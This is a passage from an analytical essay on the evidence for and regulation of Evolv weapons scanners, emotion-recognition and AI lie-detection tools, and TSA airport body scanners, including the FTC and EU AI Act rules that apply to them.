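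Evolv's advertising suggested that customers could avoid this trade-off. According to the FTC, the company claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings even when people left them in their pockets, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. It also promised that Express could screen up to 3,600 people an hour.

In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner at a school in New York State and stabbed another student. Staff then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to catch more knives. Evolv told schools that the setting would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms, and that they might need more staff. It also suggested using conveyor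 belts to pass harmless items around the scanner, as with an ordinary metal detector.

Buyers who looked for independent evidence found a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the tests and had worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings. McCormick, by contrast, had refused to submit his device to independent tests. A doctored test may mislead careful buyers more effectively than the lack of one, because careful buyers ask to see test results.

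### The 2024 settlement and its aftermath

On 26 November 2024 the FTC charged Evolv with deception and announced a settlement that all five commissioners had approved. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A federal court entered the order, which accompanies the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), on 5 December. It bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or its use of AI unless it has competent and reliable evidence that they are true. The order doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate, so Evolv may sell the same machine if it describes the machine accurately.

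Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could also cancel them within 60 days. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or later expanded their use, presumably because they had seen how the scanner performed. In *Evolv Announces Resolution of FTC Inquiry* (2024), Evolv Technology calculated that this right covered about 237 machines, roughly 4% of those installed. The company also stressed that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology.

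No school got money back. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not recover money for past deception under the provision it used to sue Evolv. The commissioners disagreed even about letting schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the charges but not that remedy. Ferguson voted for it but described it as on "the very edge" of the agency's authority. He reasoned that Evolv would be continuing the deception if it kept enforcing contracts it had won by misleading people.

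Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that shareholders had accused the company of misleading the market about its product, testing and accounts. The settlement would give them about 9% of their estimated maximum losses. Students whom the scanners failed to protect or wrongly flagged received nothing from either settlement.

The case does not seem to have hurt sales for long. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that Evolv gained 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026. That June, the Department of Homeland Security designated the company's AI bag scanner an anti-terrorism technology, a status Express already had. The designation limits a seller's liability if its product fails in a terrorist attack.

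Sellers can also promise less. When two Seattle high schools prepared to install detectors in October 2026, the supplier's national sales manager told KIRO 7 that the general idea was to detect "firearms and large knives" (*Weapons detectors to be installed in two Seattle high schools*, 2026). A parent who hears this knows that a small knife may get through, a risk that a promise to detect all weapons would have hidden.

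### False alarms per weapon in New York

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The most enthusiastic claims came from the buyer. Mayor Eric Adams called the pilot a "Sputnik moment" that would help police identify guns. Sommerfeldt reports in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* that Evolv's chief executive had told investors that March that he did not think subways were a good use for the product. Deception law applies to sellers and mostly does not cover a mayor who oversells a product his city is testing.

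ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans. That is just under 10 false alarms per knife. If each knife produced one alert, about 9% of the 130 alerts were for knives. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal weapons or pocket knives that passengers may carry. If half were legal, there were about 20 false alarms per illegal knife.

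For *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman obtained school records from Dorchester County, Maryland, through a public records request. Those records allow the same calculation over seven months.

| | New York subway | Dorchester County schools |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 | 145,460 |
| Weapons found | 12 (all knives) | 123 |
| False alarms | 118 | 33,392 |
| False alarm rate | 4.3% | 23% |
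| False alarms per weapon found | 10 | 271 |

The false alarm rate in Dorchester was about five times New York's, but the number of false alarms per weapon was 27 times as high. The rest of the difference comes from how rarely the scanners found a weapon: about once in 230 scans in New York and once in 1,180 in Dorchester. In general, if a share *p* of people carry a weapon, the scanner catches a share *D* of those weapons, and it wrongly flags a share *F* of everyone else, then

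false alarms per weapon found = *F* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*D* × *p*)

Guns on the subway are likely to be much rarer than pocket knives. Suppose one rider in 10,000 carries a gun and the scanner never misses one. At New York's false alarm rate, the scanner would raise about 430 false alarms for each gun it found. The subway has more than three million riders a day, so scanning all of them would mean stopping about 129,000 people by mistake to find 300 guns.

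Donald Maye of IPVM, a research group that has tested Evolv's scanners, told Sommerfeldt that New York's low rate of false alarms among people carrying everyday metal objects suggested a low sensitivity setting, which risks missing some weapons. The police figures count only what the scanners flagged, and nobody searched the people who walked through without setting off an alert. The figures therefore cannot support the praise from a hedge fund, an early Evolv investor, for a pilot with "zero guns pass thru". Scans were also voluntary, so anyone with a gun could use another turnstile.

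### A detector that never works and one that works in part

An alert is useful if it tells guards that a person is more likely to have a weapon. An alert from an ADE 651 or GT200 doesn't change that likelihood, because the aerial swings as readily at a bar of soap as at a bomb. In Dorchester, a student who set off the Evolv scanner was about four times as likely to be carrying a weapon as a student picked at random. In New York, the factor was about 21. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that the scanners missed no weapons, but Evolv's alerts still give guards some information.

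For the same reason, the fake detectors did more harm than the scanners to each person who relied on them. How much more depends on what each device replaced. A fake wand that replaces a hand search removes real protection. A scanner that misses some knives is still better than an unguarded door, though a school that gives up careful bag searches for it may end up less safe. Officials in Iraq and Thailand could also do far worse to someone a device wrongly flagged than a school guard can do to a student whose Chromebook sets off a scanner.

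A device that never works is easier to expose than one that sometimes does. A few dozen trials with closed boxes are enough to show that it fails, and no change in settings or training can make it work. Evolv's scanner does find guns, and satisfied customers can cite them. In November 2024 it flagged guns at schools in Illinois, Kentucky and Pittsburgh, although the Pittsburgh school failed to confiscate the weapon. The company can blame low sensitivity when the scanner misses a knife and high sensitivity when it stops a quarter of the students, and it may be right in both cases. To judge the product, a buyer needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting, but advertisements can quote the detection rate at high sensitivity and the false alarm rate at low sensitivity.

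Frequent false alarms can also lead guards to miss weapons. A guard in Dorchester who checked every alert would have found nothing in more than 99% of checks. People tend to stop looking carefully under those conditions, so the scanner protects less well than its technical detection rate suggests.

### Whether scanners deter attackers

Schools that use Evolv often defend it by saying that students leave their weapons at home because they expect the scanner to find them. A security director in Niagara Falls called it "a huge deterrent". If they are right, a scanner could be worth its cost even if it rarely found anything. Cera and Koppelman report that weapons-related incidents fell by 71% during a pilot in Alexandria, Virginia. In Prince William County, also in Virginia, the number of weapons other than firearms fell by 72% in the scanners' first school year, and the scanners found no firearms.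 An investment fund affiliated with the journalists' employer stood to gain if Evolv's shares rose, as the article discloses, but the figures come from the school districts.

A teenager who carries a knife out of habit might plausibly stop if he expects a search, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. A single district has few weapons incidents, the number varies from year to year, and schools tend to buy scanners after a bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway. Neither district's figures include a comparison with similar schools without scanners. A fall in the number of weapons found could also mean that students had learned which knives get through.

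Iraqi officials made the same argument for the ADE 651, which could not detect anything. In 2010 al-Jabiri told the BBC that bombings had fallen to less than a tenth of their former level, and gave the device some of the credit. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so an empty plastic case can deter people for as long as they think it works. A buyer therefore can't conclude from a drop in incidents, even a real one, that a detector works. A school that wants only deterrence could also buy something cheaper. Utah's Granite School District pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and, KSL reports, another $250,000 a year for guards to run the scanners. Guards account for nearly four-fifths of the total over the life of the lease, and they might deter students just as well beside an ordinary metal detector.

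The defence is weakest for the attackers whom parents fear most. Some school shooters walk in with the gun already in their hands, and a scanner at the door does not discourage someone who expects to die. An organised group can test a checkpoint by sending something harmless through it first. One vehicle loaded with rockets and missiles passed 23 Baghdad checkpoints equipped with the ADE 651.

A district that is installing scanners in stages could test the claim at little extra cost. To measure deterrence, it could randomly choose which schools get scanners first, then compare weapons incidents inside all its schools over the same year, along with anonymous surveys asking students whether they carry a weapon. Staff could also measure detection by sending concealed test weapons through the scanners without warning the guards.

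## Emotion recognition and lie detection

Emotion recognition software is harder to test than a weapons scanner, because testers cannot produce a known amount of anger in a volunteer and check whether the software detects it. Sellers and critics still disagree about whether it works, but the European Union has already banned some uses.

### From a labelled face to a feeling

Developers start with a large collection of photographs or video clips of faces. Either people label each face with an emotion, such as anger for a scowl, or actors pose the emotions. The developers then train a classifier, a program that learns which patterns go with which label. When the classifier receives a new face, it gives each label a score, and the product reports the highest-scoring label as the person's emotion.

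The training data doesn't support that last step, because the labels record only what an onlooker guessed or what an actor tried to show. A developer can truthfully report that the software matches the labels 90% of the time without knowing how often it identifies feelings correctly.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence that faces reveal feelings. It examines reliability, meaning how often people make the expected face when they have an emotion, and specificity, meaning how rarely they make it otherwise. One analysis it cites pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants and found that the expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional events on average. Most studies did not report how often it appeared without the emotion. In one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight showed the eye-wrinkling smile that supposedly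 marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

Software that infers emotions from facial expressions needs to account for how often people make an expression when they feel the emotion and how often they make it when they don't. Suppose an employee is angry for 5% of the working day and scowls during 19% of that time, but also scowls during 5% of the rest of the day because he is concentrating. He is then angry for only one-sixth of the time he spends scowling.

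People who pose an emotion make the expected face much more often than people who feel it, so a classifier trained on posed faces learns the conventional expression for each emotion. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a later study in which professional actors also departed from the convention, portraying the same emotion with many different faces.

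Barrett and colleagues report that, for every emotion tested except fear, people made the expected face more often than chance would predict. They object to diagnosing an emotion from an expression without regard to the person or the situation. This leaves open whether software that also used information about the situation and the person's habits could do better.

### What iBorderCtrl measured

Between 2016 and 2019 the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million project to speed up checks on travellers from outside the Union. It included a lie detector. Travellers answered questions from an animated policeman through a webcam at home, and software scored their small facial movements for signs of deceit. A border guard later saw the score and made the decision.

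*Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) reports that the designers assumed lying produces stress, mental effort or pleasure at fooling someone, and that these states show involuntarily on the face. But honest travellers may also be stressed when an official questions them, and may also be trying hard to look honest.

*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) examined the project's published laboratory test. In the test, 32 people acted as truthful or deceptive travellers, and some of the deceptive ones had packed soap powder as pretend drugs. Each person answered 13 questions. The software turned the videos into 86,586 short samples, each described by 38 features such as blinking, reddening and head movement. The project's researchers trained the software on 30 people, tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one deceptive, and repeated this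 nine times with different pairs.

On average, the software was right about 76% of the time for truthful people and 74% for deceptive ones, but its accuracy for individual liars ranged from 10% to 100%. With only nine liars and so much variation, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure starts at 47%, so the test does not rule out chance. When the same people appeared in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose to about 95%, probably because the software had learned their faces.

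Even if the averages held at a real border, most of the people flagged would be honest. If 5% of 10,000 travellers lied, the software would flag about 368 of the 500 liars and 2,323 honest people, so about six in seven flags would be wrong. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that about a quarter of travellers would have to be lying before a flagged person was as likely to be a liar as not.

A journalist who tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border answered 16 questions honestly, and it marked four of her answers as false. She learned her score only by filing a data access request, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). One person's result proves little, but it matches what we would expect from the laboratory error rate.

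The border trials in Hungary, Latvia and Greece should have provided better evidence. The project's final summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, calls the results "very interesting and promising" but gives no accuracy figure. The European Commission said in *Parliamentary question* (2020) that public research reports would follow later that year. Four years later, Minkin and Brandner found that the results of the real-life tests were still not public.

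Older lie detectors have similar problems. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that the polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and sweating, would be no use for screening large groups with few liars, even if it were as accurate as its sellers claimed. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million and three years testing voice analysis on benefit claimants before deciding it was not useful.

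### A 2026 test on job applicants

A newer study, *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, 2026), reports much better results, using recordings of 121 real applicants to a Taiwanese company. After the interview, the applicants completed a confidential questionnaire about how far they had promoted themselves honestly, invented achievements or hidden problems. Software tracked 468 points on each face, frame by frame, and learned to predict their answers.

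The researchers report that their models explained 91% of the variation in honest self-promotion and 84% of the variation in deception. When 30 experienced interviewers rated a separate set of 30 applicants, their ratings matched the applicants' own answers less closely than the software's predictions did.

These figures are hard to accept without a repeat on applicants to other employers. People answer short questionnaires too inconsistently for any outside measure to easily predict 91% of the variation in their answers. The comparison also favoured the software, which had been trained on 121 examples of how this company's applicants filled in the form, while the interviewers relied on their general experience. Someone who lied to an employer may also not tell a researcher the whole truth. The study justifies testing the method again, but it does not show that software can identify which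 statement in an interview is a lie.

People are also poor at detecting lies. Suen and colleagues cite a large review in which people correctly identified 61% of truthful messages and 47% of deceptive ones. A mediocre lie detector could therefore still be more accurate than an interviewer's hunch. But a popular product could make the same mistake about the same person at every company that uses it, whereas a bad interviewer affects only one employer's applicants.

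### Impossible AI

Sharma builds on the impossible tasks that Raji and colleagues described, and calls systems said to perform them "Impossible AI". His main examples are emotion recognition, predictive policing, and software that infers gender or sexuality. The systems fail for different reasons. "Criminality" is not a real human trait, so software cannot detect it. Sexual orientation is real, but he argues that software cannot infer a subjective social identity from physical features.

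In 2024 he found almost no federal action on such systems in the United States. He could find only one substantive discussion of emotion recognition in Congress after a hearing in January 2020. President Biden's long executive order on AI did not mention it. NIST, the national standards institute, treated some emotion recognition as "emerging experimental" work. A few states and cities had passed rules on hiring software, but these mostly required notice or checks for bias, neither of which establishes whether the software measures anything.

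Sharma gives several reasons for the inaction. Congress seldom passes technology laws, and American politicians dislike calling any technical task impossible. Critics have also repeated the sellers' claims, a habit called criti-hype. Senator Jeff Merkley, for example, worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Lawmakers acting on that fear might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it, while endorsing the claim that it works.

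He recommends arguing instead that the products don't work, partly through the FTC. He knew of no case where the FTC had yet acted against a false claim about what an AI product could do, though its November 2024 action against Evolv fits that description. But the FTC has no power over police departments, which are among the most likely buyers.

Calling emotion recognition from faces "impossible" goes further than what Barrett and colleagues showed. They found a weak link between faces and feelings, and better data can sometimes make a weak link useful. Sharma acknowledges that his examples may be contentious, and one of them performed much better than chance.

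### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In a study released in 2017 and published in 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University collected 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white users of an American dating site. They inferred each user's sexual orientation from the gender of the partners the user was seeking. They used an existing face recognition network to convert each photograph into a list of numbers, then trained a simple statistical model to predict orientation from those numbers.

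The accuracy test used pairs of people, one gay and one straight, so guessing would be right half the time. With one photograph of each person, the model picked correctly in 81% of male pairs and 71% of female pairs. With five photographs, it was right in 91% and 83%. Human judges, who saw one photograph of each person, were right in 61% and 54%.

Those percentages make the tool sound more precise than it would be in practice. The researchers also ran the model on a simulated group of 1,000 men, about 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men it ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were gay and 53 were straight. It missed the other 23 gay men.

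Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might shape both faces and sexual orientation. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell offered a simpler explanation, based on a survey of 8,000 Americans. Gay and straight respondents differed in how often they wore make-up, glasses or beards, and in the angle from which they photographed themselves. For women, a few yes-or-no questions about such habits predicted orientation almost as well as Wang and Kosinski's model did from one photograph.

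John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) partly supports both sides. Using 20,910 new dating photographs, he confirmed that software could predict sexual orientation better than chance. It was still 63% accurate for men and 72% for women when the photographs were blurred so heavily that little remained except colour and brightness. But his models' predictions remained consistent when the same person changed make-up, glasses, facial hair or pose, so those habits may not be the whole explanation. He left open how much of the accuracy came from the shape of the face.

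If grooming explains the result, the study provides little evidence about biology, and the model might fail on passport photographs or on people who hide their orientation. But the police could still use it on a man whose dating photographs they already have, and the harm to him would be the same whether the model relied on his jaw or his beard.

Wang and Kosinski presented their work as a warning that governments could use such software to expose gay people. Two American advocacy groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called it junk science and said the danger was that a brutal regime might believe it. Both dangers are real, but they affect partly different people. A working tool exposes gay people who have kept their orientation private, while a tool that people merely trust can harm anyone it names, and the simulation suggests that many of them would be straight. The EU AI Act covers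 both dangers by banning the use of biometric data to infer an individual's sexual orientation, whether or not the inference is correct.

### The EU ban at work and in schools

The AI Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since February 2025. According to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include it.

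Whether the ban applies depends on the system's purpose and the data it uses. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains that software may record that a newsreader is smiling but may not conclude that she is happy. A call centre may use voice analysis to track anger in its customers but not in its employees. The workplace ban also covers job applicants. It does not cover software that infers emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data.

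The rule is less clear about abilities that are not a system's main purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines suggests that being "capable of inferring emotions" may be enough for the rule to apply when a company puts a system on the market. That would add a capability test to a rule that otherwise depends on a system's purpose.

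It is also unclear whether the Act bans lie detection. Its definition of emotion recognition covers emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. Under the guidelines, the ban covers both, while the forum thinks intentions may fall outside it. Suen and colleagues' software computes an honesty score from facial movements without identifying any emotion, so a company selling European employers a similar product could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

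The Act gives two kinds of reason for the ban. The first is that the science is weak. The preamble cites "limited reliability", lack of specificity and poor generalisation, much the same shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified. The second is that the software intrudes on privacy and freedom of thought, and that workers and students are poorly placed to refuse it.

The exemptions for medical and safety uses make little sense on the first ground. If software cannot recognise distress, a hospital or a factory is a particularly dangerous place to rely on it. They make more sense on the second ground, because a patient may benefit from the reading, while a worker probably won't benefit from an employer receiving it. The guidelines interpret the exemptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, and general monitoring for stress or burnout does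 not qualify.

The science is just as weak at borders, where a traveller is hardly freer to refuse than an employee. Yet the Act classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk instead of banning it. A successor to iBorderCtrl could therefore be legal if it met the requirements for high-risk systems.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the opening post in the forum's series. The post also describes enforcement as highly fragmented. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under this ban so far. The nearest precedent is from 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank under data protection law and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. Regulators have begun to say what they would count as a violation.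 *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists software that monitors the attention of students or teachers.

### The American polygraph law

The United States restricted a disputed tool for inferring people's mental states long before the EU did. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test, or from punishing them for refusing. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reported in 1983 that research did not establish the polygraph's validity for screening employees.

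Like the EU ban, the law defines what it covers by purpose. A lie detector is a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or any similar device that someone uses to give an opinion on a person's honesty. The device does not have to be accurate to meet this definition. The definition may cover AI, but courts have not settled whether interview software is a "similar device". In *Baker v. CVS Health* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an applicant's claim that an AI-scored video interview was a lie detector under a comparable state law.

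The 1988 law exempts government employers entirely. It lets private employers use polygraphs, but not other lie detectors, for some security and pharmaceutical jobs and when investigating a theft or similar loss. In an investigation, the employer must have reasonable suspicion of the particular employee and cannot dismiss them on the test result alone.

The investigation exemption is easier to defend than the others. When an employer already has good reason to suspect someone, a larger share of the people tested will be guilty, so a smaller share of those who fail will be innocent. The exemptions for security firms and drug companies seem to reflect how much an employer could lose, which doesn't make the polygraph any more accurate.

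### Whether to ban a tool that fails

Even if deception law already covers useless products, a special ban may still be needed. An employer may know that a lie detector is poor and still use it to narrow down a large pool of applicants. A rejected applicant did not buy the product and usually cannot prove that her score was wrong. A ban protects her without requiring a court to decide what she felt during an interview.

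A ban also risks blocking a useful product along with the bad ones and making people think that a banned product must be powerful. European lawmakers reduced the second risk by stating their scientific doubts in the Act itself. The first risk depends on whether the tools improve, and the 2026 results, though doubtful, make improvement harder to dismiss.

Better accuracy would weaken the scientific objection more slowly than one might expect. Suppose a border lie detector were right about 95% of liars and 95% of honest people. If 5% of travellers lied, half of those it flagged would be honest. If it were right about 99% of each group, about one in six of those flagged would be honest. A detector with high average accuracy could also make frequent errors about people whose faces move unusually, for example because of partial paralysis.

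The objection about privacy and power would grow stronger if emotion detectors worked. An employer could use one to find out who resented a manager or feared losing a job, and employees could not realistically refuse. Like a working X-ray camera, the detector would harm people by revealing true things they had chosen to keep private. Anyone who wants the ban to outlast the current technology should therefore base it mainly on this objection.

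On that ground, however, the ban is too narrow, because an employer may not need a face or a voice to infer what someone feels. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models standard tests, most of which describe a situation in words and ask what someone feels or should do. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people in earlier studies. The tests' designers chose the correct answers, so a high score does not show that a model can tell what a particular employee feels. But a company can already give such a model its employees' emails and ask who is unhappy, and the EU's ban on emotion inference does not cover this.

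## Airport body scanners

From 2008 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened airport passengers with machines that produced a detailed picture of the body under their clothes, which X-ray spectacles had only pretended to do. It was much less certain how often that picture would lead an officer to a bomb.

The government bought the scanners and passengers were their targets, but the passengers also relied on the results, because a missed bomb could kill them.

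### Backscatter X-rays and millimetre waves

TSA bought two kinds of scanner. The first, the Rapiscan Secure 1000, used X-rays. *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues, 2014) explains how it works. A spinning disc with slits shapes the X-rays into a narrow beam, which sweeps across the person line by line. Most of the beam passes through clothing. At the skin, many of the X-rays bounce off loosely held electrons, an effect called Compton scattering, and some return to large detectors in the machine. A computer turns the amount of radiation that returns from each point into one dot of the picture.

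Flesh consists mainly of light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, which scatter many X-rays back, so skin looks white. Steel and other metals made of heavier elements absorb most of the beam, so a gun against the skin looks dark. A hospital X-ray instead records the rays that pass through the body.

X-rays can damage DNA, but the dose from each scan was tiny. The National Academies' *Airport Passenger Screening Using Backscatter X-Ray Machines* (2015) reports measurements of 11 to 33 nanosieverts per screening, when the permitted maximum was 250. The average American receives about six million nanosieverts a year from natural and medical sources, so one screening added as much radiation as one to three minutes of ordinary exposure.

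The second kind, the L-3 ProVision, sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and measures what bounces back. Clothing lets most of these waves through. Skin contains a lot of water and reflects part of them, while metal reflects nearly all. Plastics and other materials reflect different amounts, and the computer builds its picture from these differences. The waves have too little energy to knock electrons out of atoms, so they do not pose the same cancer risk as X-rays.

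Airport body scanners worked indoors and through ordinary clothes, whereas Sony's camcorder had needed sunlight and thin fabric. The National Academies say that both types of scanner could reveal genitalia, breasts, prosthetics and piercings.

### The rollout after December 2009

At first, TSA mostly used the scanners for a second check on selected passengers. On 25 December 2009, a man tried to set off plastic explosives hidden in his underwear on a Northwest Airlines flight to Detroit. Metal detectors cannot find plastic explosives. In response, TSA sped up its purchases and made the scanners a first check for ordinary passengers. By late 2010, they were a primary screening method at most busy airports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes in Airport Passenger Screening Technologies and Procedures* (2010).

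The attack was a good reason to look for non-metallic bombs, but a weaker reason to use these scanners. The bomber boarded in Amsterdam, so no scanner at an American airport would have screened him. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in 2010 that it was unclear whether the scanners would have detected his device.

Critics called the scans "virtual strip searches". Some of the anger in autumn 2010 was about the more thorough pat-downs that TSA introduced at about the same time, which were the only alternative for passengers who refused the scanner. But some travellers with metal joints, who set off every metal detector, told TSA that they preferred a scan because it was quicker and less unpleasant than a search by hand.

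Newspapers had published sample images from the scanners for years, so people already knew in 2010 what the machines could show, but far more travelers now had to go through them. Few people questioned the agency's purpose, but it did little to calm those being scanned.

### The dispute over stored images

TSA assured the public that its scanners "cannot store, print, transmit or save the image". An officer in a separate room viewed each image and deleted it once the passenger was cleared. The officer at the checkpoint never saw it.

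The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaigning group in Washington, sued for the scanners' technical documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Preliminary Analysis* (Rotenberg, Verdi and McCall, 2010), EPIC's memo on the first batch, reported that TSA's specifications required the machines to store and export images in a "test mode" and to have hard discs, USB connections and ten adjustable levels of privacy. Level Z users, who included headquarters staff and maintenance contractors, could enter test mode, switch off the image filters and export raw images.

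Two days later, Blogger Bob (2010) replied in *Advanced Imaging Technology*, a post on TSA's official blog, that test mode was for laboratories. According to the post, manufacturers disabled storage before delivering a machine to an airport, and checkpoint officers could not turn it back on. TSA had said the same in its published privacy assessment since before the lawsuit.

The public assurance was false about what the machines had been built to do, though it may well have been true of how TSA had set them up. Passengers could not inspect the settings. In a letter to Congress, the agency did not dispute that someone could activate test mode in an airport. It said only that this "would" not happen, according to EPIC's *TSA Concedes Body Scanners Store and Record Images* (2010).

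EPIC also learned that the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, held about 2,000 scanner images. EPIC (2011) reported that a federal court let the department keep them secret. The specifications described test images as pictures of people who were not passengers, and EPIC did not show that TSA had kept a picture of any passenger.

The US Marshals Service, a different agency that guards federal courts, had kept images of the public. In August 2010 it admitted to EPIC that a scanner at the courthouse in Orlando, Florida, held 35,314 of them, collected in about six months. Anderson (2010), in *Senators want to know why U.S. Marshals Service is keeping body scan*, reports the service's explanation that the machine saved images to its hard drive automatically. A supervisor told the *Orlando Sentinel* that the images were "not saved for any specific purpose", and two senators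 quoted the remark in a letter to the service demanding answers.

That November the technology site Gizmodo published 100 of the pictures, with identifying features removed, in *One Hundred Naked Citizens*. The pictures were less revealing than the title suggested. The Orlando machine, made by Brijot, measured the faint millimetre waves that bodies give off naturally, and its images were far coarser than those from airport scanners. TSA did not operate the Orlando machine and repeated that its own machines could not save anything.

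The leak was therefore poor evidence about what happened at airports, but better evidence of how an agency can collect many body images without deciding to, by leaving a machine on its normal settings.

### A generic figure replaces the body

L-3 had already developed a technical solution, automatic target recognition software, which examines the scan so that no officer has to. It looks for irregular contours, patterns and shapes, then marks their location with a box on a plain outline of a person. An officer pats down only the marked area. Biesecker reports in *Senators Want Napolitano To Review Auto-Detect Capability On AIT Machines* that three senators had seen the software in use at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and asked the department to consider it.

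TSA began testing the software on its millimetre-wave machines in February 2011. A year later Congress required it on every body scanner used on airline passengers. The law requires a generic image "that is the same as the images produced for all other screened individuals". The deadline later moved from June 2012 to June 2013.

L-3's machines met the requirement. Rapiscan could not produce software that passed TSA's tests, so the agency ended its contract in January 2013 (TSA, *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated*, 2013). At the time, 174 of Rapiscan's machines were still at airports (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *TSA ends contract with producer of body scanners*). The agency was also investigating whether Rapiscan had faked test data, but officials said the investigation had not affected the decision. All 250 Rapiscan scanners were gone from airports by the end of May.

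The American law did not forbid X-rays, and TSA had even ordered a new backscatter model from another company for testing, this time with the privacy software. Many people nevertheless assumed that TSA had removed the old scanners because of radiation. The European Union had excluded X-ray scanners from its airports in 2011, and ProPublica's *TSA removes X-ray body scanners from airports* says that the United States was almost alone in using them on passengers.

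Congress based its rule on capability, limiting what the machines could show regardless of what TSA promised about deleting pictures. But the rule applied only to airline passenger screening. TSA said the withdrawn machines would go to "other mission priorities within the government". UC San Diego reported in 2014 that jails and courthouses were getting them, so a jail visitor might be scanned by a machine that Congress had found unacceptable for airline passengers.

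The generic figure also left part of the privacy problem unsolved. The software can mark an insulin pump or a prosthesis as suspicious, and the passenger must then explain it to an officer in public. EPIC asked whether a raw image still existed. TSA later answered that its current machines create only internal computer code, which they cannot store or transmit. Passengers have to take the agency's word for this, as with the earlier assurance, but they can see that the officer is looking at an outline.

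### A backscatter scanner bought on eBay

Mowery and colleagues, computer scientists at three American universities, published the first laboratory tests of a body scanner that were independent of its manufacturer and customers. They bought an unused Secure 1000 on eBay from a seller who had acquired it at a surplus auction from a US government facility in Europe.

The researchers first tested the scanner against someone who ignores how it works. Guns, knives and blocks of simulated explosive showed up clearly when carried in an obvious way. Sandia National Laboratories had found broadly similar results in a 1991 government study of a prototype.

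The researchers then acted as an attacker who understands the machine and can practise on it. They concluded that such an attacker could get guns, knives and explosives past the operator. They blamed designers and officials for not planning for opponents who adapt. Using the scanner together with a metal detector would have helped, but TSA had used it instead of one.

However, the researchers found that the machine's simple, separate safety controls largely resisted attempts to raise its radiation dose. Their first attempts to evade detection also often failed, and they succeeded reliably only after practising repeatedly on the machine. Keeping scanners away from attackers might therefore be a useful defence, even though keeping the technical details secret had not stopped outsiders from working out weaknesses on paper. But the government had sold this scanner as surplus, and another remained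 on eBay for months.

The study is limited evidence about airport security. The scanner it examined was an older model than TSA's and ran different software, and the results do not apply to millimetre-wave machines. The researchers also said they could not rule out TSA's claim that body scanners were the best available compromise. The last backscatter machine had been out of American airports for a year when they told the department and Rapiscan about their findings in May 2014.

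### Covert tests at the checkpoints

In 2011 the department's inspector general secretly tested the first generation of scanners in airports and also found "significant vulnerabilities", but the details were classified.

The inspector general repeated the exercise in 2015 at eight airports, which by then had only millimetre-wave machines with the generic figure. The Washington Times (2015) reported leaked results showing that officers had failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. Seventy tests is a small sample, but a result this bad would have been extremely unlikely if the checkpoints had been stopping even a quarter of such attempts.

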